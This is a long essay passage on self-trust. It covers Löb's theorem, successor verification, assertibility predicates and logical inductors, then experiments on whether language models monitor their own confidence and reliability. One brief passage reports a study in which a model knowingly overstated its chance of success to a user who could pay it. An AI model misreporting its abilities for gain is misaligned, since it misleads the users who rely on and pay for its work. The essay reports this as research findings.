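The machine can prove A in this case, since the assistant has done so in the same system. But general trust in the assistant is not enough to prove it. The machine has to find its own proof, or fetch the assistant's proof and check every line, although it already knows what the result will be. Löb's theorem leaves open whether □A → A sometimes has a much shorter proof than A, and Levine lists how much shorter it can be as an open problem.

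The machine can't trust itself in this way either. Suppose it proves that a certain procedure would produce a proof of A, but that proof would be too long for it to write out. It still isn't allowed to open the gate. Artemov's result doesn't help, because the machine can endorse a particular proof only when it has that proof, and then it can simply follow the proof to A.

The designers could let the machine open the gate when it has proved either A or □A. The machine would then act on its assistant's reports without having proved that provable sentences are true. This would still be bare reliance, and only the designers would need a reason to think the system is sound.

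Weaver gives two cases that this change doesn't solve. In one, opening the gate is safe if the water stays below the bank at every future hour. The machine proves that, for each hour, there is a proof that the water stays below the bank at that hour. It may still be unable to prove that the water stays below the bank at *every* hour, or even that this is provable. The designers can't choose a system in which this step always works. PA can prove that, for every number, there is a proof that the number doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, by the same reasoning as the worthless method above. If PA could always move from such a result to the general claim, it would prove its own consistency. The same is true of any consistent system of this kind.

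In the other case, the machine proves "A or □A" but neither A nor □A on its own, either of which would let it open the gate. The designers might tell it to ignore the boxes and treat □A as A. That would be dangerous, because PA proves that if its own consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable. Without the boxes, this becomes "If PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

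These difficulties get worse when a machine builds a successor that will make its own decisions. The first machine then has to approve in advance everything the successor might conclude and act on. LessWrong's *tiling agents* uses the name *Löbian obstacle* for an agent's inability to prove that its successors' conclusions will be true. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) lists it among the obstacles to verifying more capable successors or delegating to them.

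### Adding the schema from outside

Someone who believes that a system T is sound can add its soundness schema to T as new axioms, which gives a new system, T₁. If T is sound, then T₁ is too, and T₁ proves that T is consistent, which T can't do. But the new axioms cover only proofs in T. Proofs in T₁ can also use the new axioms, and by Löb's theorem T₁ can't prove the soundness schema for those proofs. Adding T₁'s own schema gives a still stronger system, T₂, which can't prove its own schema either. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied such sequences, which can continue beyond every finite stage.

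Each system's soundness is proved in a stronger one, so the strongest system in use is always left unchecked. A gate machine using T₂ can act on proofs that its assistant finds in T₁ or T, but not on proofs in T₂. To prove that a successor's reasoning is sound, the machine has to give the successor a weaker system. A line of machines that began with T₁₀ would be back to T after ten generations. Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to keep an endless line of successors above a fixed level of strength. He calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable.

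### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's own solution lets the machine approve its theorems without calling them true. He calls a sentence φ *assertible*, written Wφ, if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. His axioms include *capture*, φ → Wφ, but not *release*, Wφ → φ.

Weaver uses intuitionistic logic for assertibility, so he does not assume that every sentence about it is either true or false. He reads capture as the claim that any proof of φ can be recognised as one, and so provides a proof that φ is provable. He can therefore accept capture even though some truths seem to have no justification. Release seems equally natural, but accepting it means endorsing all justifications at once, including any that rely on release.

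Other axioms let the system reason about assertibility, for example by treating "φ and ψ" as assertible when each part is. One more axiom states that the system's main axioms are assertible. The system can then go through any proof line by line and show that each line is assertible, because the axioms are and the rules preserve assertibility. So it proves, in a single sentence, that everything it proves is assertible. It also proves that its consistency is assertible.

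This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system never proves that assertible sentences are true. To see why that matters, let L be the sentence "L isn't assertible."

1. Suppose L. Then L isn't assertible, because that is what L says.
2. But by capture, L is assertible. This is a contradiction, so L is false.
3. With release, if L were assertible it would be true, and it is false. So L isn't assertible.
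4. But that is what L says, so L is true after all, which contradicts line 2.

Without release, the argument stops harmlessly at line 2.

Weaver also has the designers adopt a rule that if φ permits an act, so does Wφ. The assistant's report, □A, gives WA, so under this rule the machine may open the gate. "A or □A" also gives WA, because each alternative does. If for each hour there is a proof that the water will stay below the bank during that hour, each of those claims is assertible, and one of the axioms makes the claim about all the hours assertible too.

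This solves the puzzles about assistants that look for proofs, but it doesn't settle whether the machine has endorsed its own soundness. The machine has proved that its theorems are assertible, and it treats assertible sentences as good enough to act on because its designers gave it a rule to do so. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the enlarged one will never prove that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. But this reassures only someone who already thinks the original system is sound.

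A machine could start with PA plus the false claim that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, this system is consistent if PA is. Weaver shows that once the system has the assertibility predicate, it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every sentence is then assertible, and the machine may do anything for which it has a rule. But it also proves that all its theorems are assertible, just as a machine with a sound system does, so such a proof doesn't show which systems deserve trust.

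Approving a successor's future actions remains harder. Weaver's solution gives each machine in an endless line a slightly different standard for acting, but he admits that it is nonstandard. More simply, he suggests letting the second machine look for proofs but not act.

### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach approaches the problem through logics of knowledge and belief, where Kφ means that a person knows φ, and Bφ that she believes it. He points out that Löb's proof works for knowledge or belief as well as provability, as long as the logic has self-referential sentences, necessitation, distribution and introspection. Standard logics of knowledge have the last three. They also have the *truth* axiom, Kφ → φ, because nobody can know something false. If self-referential sentences are allowed, Löb's theorem then implies that she knows every φ, including 0 = 1. Standard logics of belief lead to a similar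 contradiction because they assume that her beliefs are consistent.

One way to avoid this is to use a language without self-reference. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) has an axiom called Trust, B(Bφ → φ), meaning that people believe their beliefs are true. Such an axiom is safe if the language can't express a sentence like ψ. Ahrenbach thinks this doesn't solve the problem for human-like reasoners, who can easily think about self-referential sentences.

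He gives up introspection instead, so that a person can know or believe something without knowing or believing that she does. In one of his logics, he replaces introspection with a weaker axiom called *Reasonable Belief*.

Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ

Under this axiom, she believes φ only if she doesn't believe that she fails to know it. His other logic uses *Supported Belief*, Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ, under which she believes φ only if she doesn't know that she fails to know it. These axioms rule out certain unfavourable views of one's own beliefs without requiring a favourable one, so a toddler with no views about her knowledge satisfies both.

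Ahrenbach proves that introspection does not follow for belief in these logics, so Löb's proof doesn't work in them. But the logics have the truth axiom and necessitation for knowledge, which are enough for a contradiction once self-reference allows a sentence such as "I don't know this sentence".

1. Suppose she knows κ. Then κ is true, so she doesn't know it, which is a contradiction.
2. So she doesn't know κ, which is what κ says. The logic therefore proves κ.
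3. By necessitation, she knows κ, which contradicts line 2.

The argument, a version of the *paradox of the knower*, doesn't use introspection, so these logics are inconsistent when used for knowledge in a language that can express κ. The argument doesn't work for belief, because the logics don't include the principle that beliefs are always true.

Giving up introspection may suit people, who can believe things without realising it. But the gate machine can't give it up, because introspection about provability follows from the ability to check proofs, which the machine needs in order to use them.

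### Logical inductors

A reasoner can also partly trust its conclusions without being certain of them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes programs called *logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to sentences and revise them each day. A logical inductor might give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, then move that probability towards 0% or 100% as it learns more.

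Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a share in a sentence with a probability of 10% costs 10 cents. A program is a logical inductor if no strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits by trading with it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such programs exist.

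A logical inductor's current probability for a sentence roughly equals its expected later probability. This isn't enough for self-trust. Someone might be 50% sure of a claim and also think that by next year she will be certain of the wrong answer. Her expected later probability is still 50%, but she doesn't trust her later judgment at all.

A reasoner that trusts itself should adjust its present probability for a statement when it learns about its later one. If it learns that it will later be more than 90% sure of φ, it should now be at least about 90% sure.

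P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

But this can't hold for every sentence. Let χ be the sentence "My later probability for χ will be below p". If the reasoner learned that its later probability for χ would be above p, it would know that χ was false and should give it a probability near zero. Knowing exactly which side of p the later probability falls on lets the present reasoner judge χ more accurately than the later one.

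Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no question of whether the later probability exceeds p with a number, Ind, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 across a narrow band near p. In the property below, E_now is the reasoner's current expected value of a quantity, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise.

E_now[1(φ) × Ind(P_later(φ) > p)] ≳ p × E_now[Ind(P_later(φ) > p)]

Suppose a logical inductor thinks there is a 40% chance that its later probability for φ will be clearly above 90%. Ignoring the blurred band, it should then give a probability of at least about 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, to both φ being true and its later probability being above 90%. Dividing 36% by 40% gives the 90% in the simpler version. For sentences like χ, a logical inductor's probabilities approach p, where the blurred test no longer clearly separates one side from the other.

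The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from a shortfall that shrinks towards zero as the days go on". The property holds only in the limit because the definition rules out *unlimited* profits. A trader who exploited the program's lack of self-trust for a thousand days and then stopped would make only a limited profit. So a logical inductor may fall far short of self-trust for a long time, and the theorem gives no bound on how long. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how quickly such properties take hold are poor. Their program also uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on.

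A logical inductor avoids Gödel's theorem because it never needs to be certain of its own soundness. If the system it learns from can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency, the inductor's probability for that consistency settles strictly between 0 and 1. But if the system is consistent, the inductor becomes nearly certain that no contradiction will turn up within any computable time limit. This comes much closer than the other proposals to a favourable view of its own reliability, because it concerns how far its later conclusions can be trusted and not just what they permit. But the designers of the gate machine couldn't use it to decide when to start relying on the machine's judgment.

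### Are people who accept a theory committed to its soundness?

A mathematician who uses Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove in PA that it is sound, but she would probably say it is if asked. According to the *implicit commitment thesis*, accepting a theory already commits her to its consistency or, in stronger versions, its soundness. Feferman tried to make such commitments explicit through sequences of increasingly strong systems. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) cites the thesis to support adding PA's consistency to PA. It also cites Leon Horsten's argument that reflecting on one's acceptance of a theory naturally leads to endorsing its consistency.

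In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) derive a strong version of the thesis from two principles that look weak. Under *invariance*, roughly, if a simple procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof in another, then accepting the second theory brings all the commitments of accepting the first. Under *reflection*, if a theory has every numerical instance of a claim as an axiom, and a very weak theory can prove that it does, then accepting the first theory commits one to the general claim. For PA, the argument runs as follows.

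1. For each particular number m, PA proves that if m codes a proof of φ, then φ.
2. So someone can add all these conditionals to PA as axioms without adding any theorems.
3. By invariance, accepting PA brings all the commitments of accepting this enlarged list of axioms.
4. By reflection, the enlarged list commits her to the general claim that if *any* number codes a proof of φ, then φ.
5. So accepting PA commits her to the soundness schema.

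Their full result is slightly stronger, because it also covers formulas about all numbers at once. Neither principle takes her beyond PA by itself, since Łełyk and Nicolai show that each has an interpretation on which it adds no theorems. The two together do take her beyond PA, so someone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

She might reject reflection because it moves from a list of instances to a general claim, as in the case of the water level. A person who accepts each conditional because she could check it might decline to say anything about all of them together. But it isn't clear that anyone accepts infinitely many axioms one at a time. She presumably accepts them because of a general description of what they say, and it would then be odd to accept the whole list but refuse the generalisation. She could also reject invariance, arguing that being able to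 derive a sentence is different from taking it as an axiom. That would be easier to defend if she had some reason to treat her original axioms differently from the new ones.

The argument can also be repeated. If accepting PA commits her to PA plus its soundness schema, accepting that system commits her to a stronger one, and so on. Łełyk and Nicolai welcome this and extend their account to longer sequences. Someone who thinks PA marks the limit of the arithmetic she understands could take this as a reason to doubt the thesis, since the thesis doesn't let her stop at PA.

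Even if the thesis is true, the mathematician can be committed to the soundness of PA without believing that PA is sound. She may never have thought about it, just as the adult in the earlier example had never thought about whether his eyes were reliable. The thesis would require her to accept that PA is sound if the question comes up, and it would rule out using PA while denying its soundness.

*Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) discusses a weaker requirement for theories of truth, that a trustworthy theory should be *compatible* with its own soundness. Some consistent theories fail this test. PA plus the claim that PA is inconsistent proves that it can prove 0 = 1, so anyone who adds that its theorems are true gets a contradiction. But a false theory can pass. If standard set theory is consistent, then PA plus the claim that set theory is inconsistent is a false theory. By Gödel's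 theorem, adding the same claim to set theory produces no contradiction, and the resulting theory proves that the false arithmetical theory is sound. Passing the test is therefore much like surviving one's own criticism in Foley's sense, which even a brain in a vat can do.

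## Do language models have a view of their own reliability?

A language model such as GPT-5 or Claude is a program, not a system of axioms and proofs. Given a text, it calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of human writing, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. The trained model can answer questions about history, write computer programs, and produce sentences such as "I'm about 80% sure" or "I may be wrong".

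A model could produce these sentences without having the view of its own reliability that they seem to express. Researchers have found some evidence of bare reliance, confidence monitoring and source assessment in language models. The evidence for reliability beliefs is much weaker, and philosophers disagree about whether a model has beliefs at all.

### Building on its own mistakes

A language model relies on its own output in a practical sense, because each word it produces depends on the words before it. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. None gave the right title or year. Kalai and colleagues also argue mathematically that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

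In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui found that models corrected the same mistake much more often when it was in a user's message than when it was in their own output. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across fourteen open-source models. Roughly speaking, they missed almost two-thirds of the mistakes in their own output that they could correct when someone else seemed to have made them. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%.

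Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often find the mistake but usually carried on without looking for it. Tsui suggests that their training data contained few examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. To show that "Wait" makes a model check its work, one would also have to add it after correct answers, because a model that changed its answer whenever the word appeared would do well on a test full of mistakes but would also abandon correct answers.

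Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model typically has no explicit way to know which words in a text are its own. The models may just have learned to continue smoothly from whatever appears in their part of a conversation, so it would be wrong to conclude that they have a high opinion of themselves. If a model's answers count as beliefs, continuing in this way is what we would expect of bare reliance.

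### What calibration measures

Researchers who look for confidence monitoring in a model usually begin by testing how accurate its confidence signal is. Confidence ratings are *calibrated* if they match how often the answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and is well calibrated, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence ratings don't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help a user find the 30 mistakes. A second model also gets 70 right, but gives 95% confidence on each right answer and 85% on each wrong one. This model is badly overconfident, yet a user who ignores every answer rated below 90% will avoid all its mistakes.

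The second model's ratings *discriminate* between right and wrong answers. Researchers measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is 50% for useless ratings and 100% for the second model. A reasoner that only has to decide when to ask for help mainly needs discrimination, because it can learn the rating below which it should ask.

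Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence by the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter, rather than by asking for a rating in words. They also had models produce an answer and then judge whether it was true. When the largest model gave its answer more than a 50% chance of being true, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

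In another experiment, they trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's estimate was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a relevant encyclopedia article before the question. However, the models' estimates were often badly calibrated on kinds of task the training had not covered.

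Most of these models had not been trained with reinforcement learning. When Kadavath and colleagues tested some that had, the probabilities were poorly calibrated, though making every probability less extreme by a fixed rule largely solved the problem.

### Confidence in words

People who use a model usually see only its words, so many recent tests ask it to state its confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some were physical puzzles or precise calculations, and others asked for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

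The researchers used the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Answerer | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| Guessing at random with 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
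| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with a constant 25% confidence. A model that always gave 95% confidence and was right 60% of the time would score about 0.36, so Flash-Lite's ratings were very poor.

The Brier score also depends on how many questions someone gets right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and would have scored about 0.143 by giving 82.7% for every answer. Its actual score was better, so its ratings carried some information. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, and a constant rating would have scored 0.208. Since the volunteer's actual score was similar to Gemini's, the human ratings were much more informative, perhaps because a person who has just searched the internet can tell whether the search succeeded.

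But someone can get part of this improvement just by recognising the kind of question. The volunteer got 92% of the physical puzzles right and 28% of the unanswerable questions. Giving the volunteer's average success rate for each of the four kinds would have scored about 0.157, roughly halfway between 0.208 and 0.105. The models also seem to have responded to the kind of question. On the unanswerable ones, the stronger models usually gave 25%, though they guessed right far more than a quarter of the time.

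Other tests give less encouraging results. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with three to nine billion parameters gave close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong. Larger models can also fail. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to work out which answer came from a teenager. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. This was only one task, but it shows that accurate confidence ratings on general questions may not carry over to an unusual one.

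### Signals inside the network

Researchers can also look for confidence in a model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates while processing text. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this, mainly with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, to find out whether the model evaluates an answer only when asked how confident it is, or has already done so by then.

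A model of this kind processes text in order, so its activations at one point can't depend on anything that comes later. The researchers examined the line break immediately after an answer, before the request for a confidence rating. When they pushed the activations there towards those typical of high confidence, the model later stated higher confidence, and when they pushed them the opposite way, it stated lower confidence. They also copied the activations from a low-confidence answer into the same place after a high-confidence answer, and the stated confidence fell even though the question and answer stayed the same.

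The signal at the line break also predicted the stated confidence better than the probabilities of the answer's words did on their own. This matters because a fluent answer can have probable words and still be wrong. The model seems to evaluate how well the answer fits the question without being prompted to. But its ratings were only moderately good, with a right answer rated higher than a wrong one about 71% of the time.

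*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) helps explain why a model's stated confidence can be less accurate than the information inside it. It describes a small group of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Changing ten of them made the ratings much better calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's signal of accuracy and its stated confidence lay in independent directions in its activations. These results are compatible with those from Gemma, because a model may evaluate its answer and also have a general tendency to state high confidence. The number it gives would then reflect both.

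Researchers have also tested whether models can detect changes to their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, such as poetry, to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an "injected thought". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported one when there was none. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with open models and examined a less demanding explanation, that a model detects an anomaly because the added pattern makes the preceding text look unlikely.

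If Lindsey's result holds up, models can sometimes report on their own internal states. But noticing a planted thought about poetry doesn't require knowing how often one's answers are right, just as a person can notice a tune running through her head without knowing how good her memory for tunes is.

### Passing on a question

A signal counts as confidence monitoring only if it affects behaviour, however accurate it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapted the animal experiments in which a monkey can decline a test. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers recorded their confidence. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

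Low confidence in the first round predicted which questions the models declined in the second, about ten times as strongly as the alternatives the researchers considered, such as the question's topic and wording. Stated confidence helped predict which questions the models declined even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities of the answers. Gemma declined less when the researchers pushed its activations towards high confidence and more when they pushed them towards low confidence.

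As with the dolphin's third paddle, a model might have declined by default when it didn't strongly favour any answer. The test with Gemma doesn't fully exclude this. The researchers found their direction by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred its best answer over declining with cases in which the preference was slight, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to decline rather than confidence. But the earlier ratings came from a round without the option to decline, so the behaviour at least follows a signal that was already there.

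Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used a game in which a model could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The team's aim was to get as many questions right as possible. A model that can use its own confidence should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

Many models did so to some extent. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, the correlation between getting a question right beforehand and choosing to answer it was at most 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. It was nearly 0.5 when he used the model's earlier uncertainty instead of whether it had been right. Newer models generally did better. They could also succeed when they had to decide whether to answer and the answers themselves were not among the options, which makes the default explanation less likely.

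But the models often relied on misleading signs of difficulty. Several were more likely to hand a question to their teammate if it asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever did better than its stronger player would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Some models answered too many questions themselves even when the teammate had a perfect record. A trained habit of answering may therefore have hidden some of their ability to judge whether they would be right.

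Ackerman also tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. He told a model that its previous answer to a question had been wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To account for random changes, he also ran a version in which he told the model that its answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best changed only about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models, none of the simpler explanations he tested, such as choosing at random, could account for the result on both sets of questions.

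Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that some models monitor their own confidence. This monitoring is weak and easily disrupted, but the experiments tested models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may be better at it.

### Learning from failed contracts

Models can judge other sources by their record. In Ackerman's game, nearly all of them handed more questions to a teammate that had done well, much as preschoolers prefer an adult who has named things correctly. It is harder to show that models judge their own abilities by their record.

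Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher chances to tasks they solved. The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts for such tasks. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of solving each one. A model that put its chance at 80% would predict an average gain of 60 cents per contract, but would make nothing on average if it accepted them all.

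The earlier contracts and results stayed in the text, so the models could learn from them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It avoided many losses by becoming more cautious in general, although it was no better at telling which tasks it could do.

This is the best evidence here of a model assessing itself as a source, but the model may have learned only that contracts in this series often lose money. Researchers could test this simpler explanation by telling some models that the same record is another contractor's, or by switching to a different kind of task, such as translation, halfway through. A model that had learned to distrust its own ability to program should be more cautious after its own failures than after another contractor's, and should accept translation contracts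 as readily as before.

There was also a gap between the models' predictions and their choices. All of them put their average chance of success above 50%, even when turning down about half the contracts. Barkan and colleagues explain this as dislike of risk, and find that the choices were roughly rational given the stated chances. But they estimated each model's attitude to risk from those same choices. The stated chance may instead have been too high, with a more cautious estimate guiding the decision.

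Experience doesn't always make models more cautious. Barkan and colleagues also had ten models estimate their chances repeatedly while working on long programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they would complete than on tasks they would fail. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. Some of the apparent overconfidence could come from faulty tests rejecting correct programs. But *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also reports that models consistently overestimated their success on tasks with many steps.

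### What is "I may be wrong" worth?

A person who says "I may be wrong" usually says it because she has some doubt. A model may say it because it was trained to sound modest. If people give higher ratings to modest answers, reinforcement learning will make the model produce them whatever its internal signal is, even when it is nearly certain to be right. In Lindsey's experiments, a model correctly reported an injected thought about poetry, then added that it was uncertain whether it had detected anything. One can't tell from the words whether this reflected a weak signal or a habit of sounding modest.

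Incentives can also push stated confidence upwards. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told a model its true chance of success on each task, then had it report high or low confidence to a user who could pay it to do the task. On hard tasks, where its chance was low, it reported high confidence 56% of the time. A model can therefore have accurate information about its chances and still misreport them.

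The simplest control is to compare how often a model expresses doubt in its right and wrong answers. Suppose it gets 80 answers out of 100 right and adds "I may be wrong" to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The user can't use the sentence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. If the model adds it to 16 of the 20 wrong answers and only 8 of the 80 right ones, the sentence is a useful warning. It still might not reflect a view of the model's own abilities, because the model may have learned which questions people find hard, and most answerers might make the same mistakes.

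A further control is to see whether another model can predict the mistakes just as well. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size that they had trained on different text. On questions that only one of them could answer, each model's average estimate of its own chance of being right was about 47% when it was the one that could answer, and about 41% when it wasn't. This small difference suggests that the estimates were partly about the particular model. By contrast, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were no better at predicting their own success than at predicting each other's, even after training on the task. Accurate predictions therefore aren't evidence that models have special access to their own workings. The models may still have a view of themselves, since a person can know her own weaknesses even if outsiders know them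 just as well.

Researchers can also change the internal signal and see whether the model's words change, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma. This is better evidence that the words depend on something inside the model. But it supports only a link between the words and confidence in one answer, whereas a reliability belief is about a whole faculty or practice.

A stronger test would resemble the case of the pilot and the altimeter. Researchers could tell a model that a fault in its latest version has damaged its recall of dates but nothing else. They could then see whether it looked up dates more often, kept relying on its arithmetic, and returned to its old habits when told the report was mistaken. As a control, other copies would get the same report about a different model. If a model passed in many unfamiliar settings, its behaviour would be hard to explain as a habit of sounding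 modest. None of the experiments above tests this combination, so they don't establish that models have beliefs about their own reliability.

### Does a model believe anything?

All this leaves open whether models have beliefs. On a permissive view, a belief is any state that represents how things are, changes with evidence, and combines with aims to produce sensible choices. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held, roughly, that something has beliefs if attributing them is a good way to predict what it does. The contract experiment fits this view quite well, because the models' choices made sense given their stated chances of success and the payments on offer.

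A sceptic can answer that models learn to produce what people would write, which is different from believing it. Someone who has read enough horoscopes can write a convincing one without believing it. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". The sceptic can also point out that models' answers are unstable. In Ackerman's game, the models changed their earlier answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer, although nothing relevant had changed. It would be odd to say that a person had an opinion about the capital of a country if her answer changed whenever someone rephrased the question.

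Someone who thinks the models have beliefs could reply that people are also inconsistent, especially about things they barely know, and that the models gave the same answer in most cases. Gemma's signal also carries information beyond how likely the words of an answer are. But it might still represent whether people would accept the answer rather than whether it is true. The two sides would expect different results where the truth differs from common opinion, for example on popular misconceptions. Even this test is hard to interpret, because the training text also contains corrections of most misconceptions.

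It seems best to decide this case by case. It is reasonable to call a model's answer about its own reliability a belief when the model gives the same answer however the question is worded and uses that answer to plan. There is little reason to do so when the answer changes with the wording. Someone who thinks that beliefs require consciousness or a body will reject both conclusions, and measuring the model's confidence will not change their mind.

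### Would a model trust itself?

If models have beliefs, they can fairly easily meet Fricker's standard for self-trust, because reliance is enough. A model that calculates a total and then orders that many parts is relying on its arithmetic, and it might do so even while writing "I am often wrong about arithmetic".

Tanesini also requires feelings of certainty and confidence in one's willpower. The signal in Gemma functions partly like such a feeling, since it is about a particular answer, and a similar signal affects whether the model answers or declines. But these experiments don't show that a model feels anything. A model may have part of what Tanesini describes if only the function matters, but nobody knows whether it does if the feeling itself is required.

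Zagzebski requires both a feeling of trust and a belief that one is reliable, and the evidence so far doesn't show that models have either. Lehrer requires a judgment that one is trustworthy, which a model can easily write down. But the model would also have to evaluate what it accepts, and its judgment about itself would have to affect what it accepts next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's growing caution is a small step toward this, if the caution was about the model's own abilities and not just the contracts.

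Dormandy's account is the hardest for a model to satisfy, because the model would have to hold itself to a norm of inquiring well. Models often apologise for mistakes, but training can produce an apology as easily as it can produce "I may be wrong". There would be better evidence that a model held itself to this norm if it took more care after a mistake without being asked, even when nobody would check the result. Even then, Boghossian would hold the designers and users, not the model, responsible for its bad reasoning.
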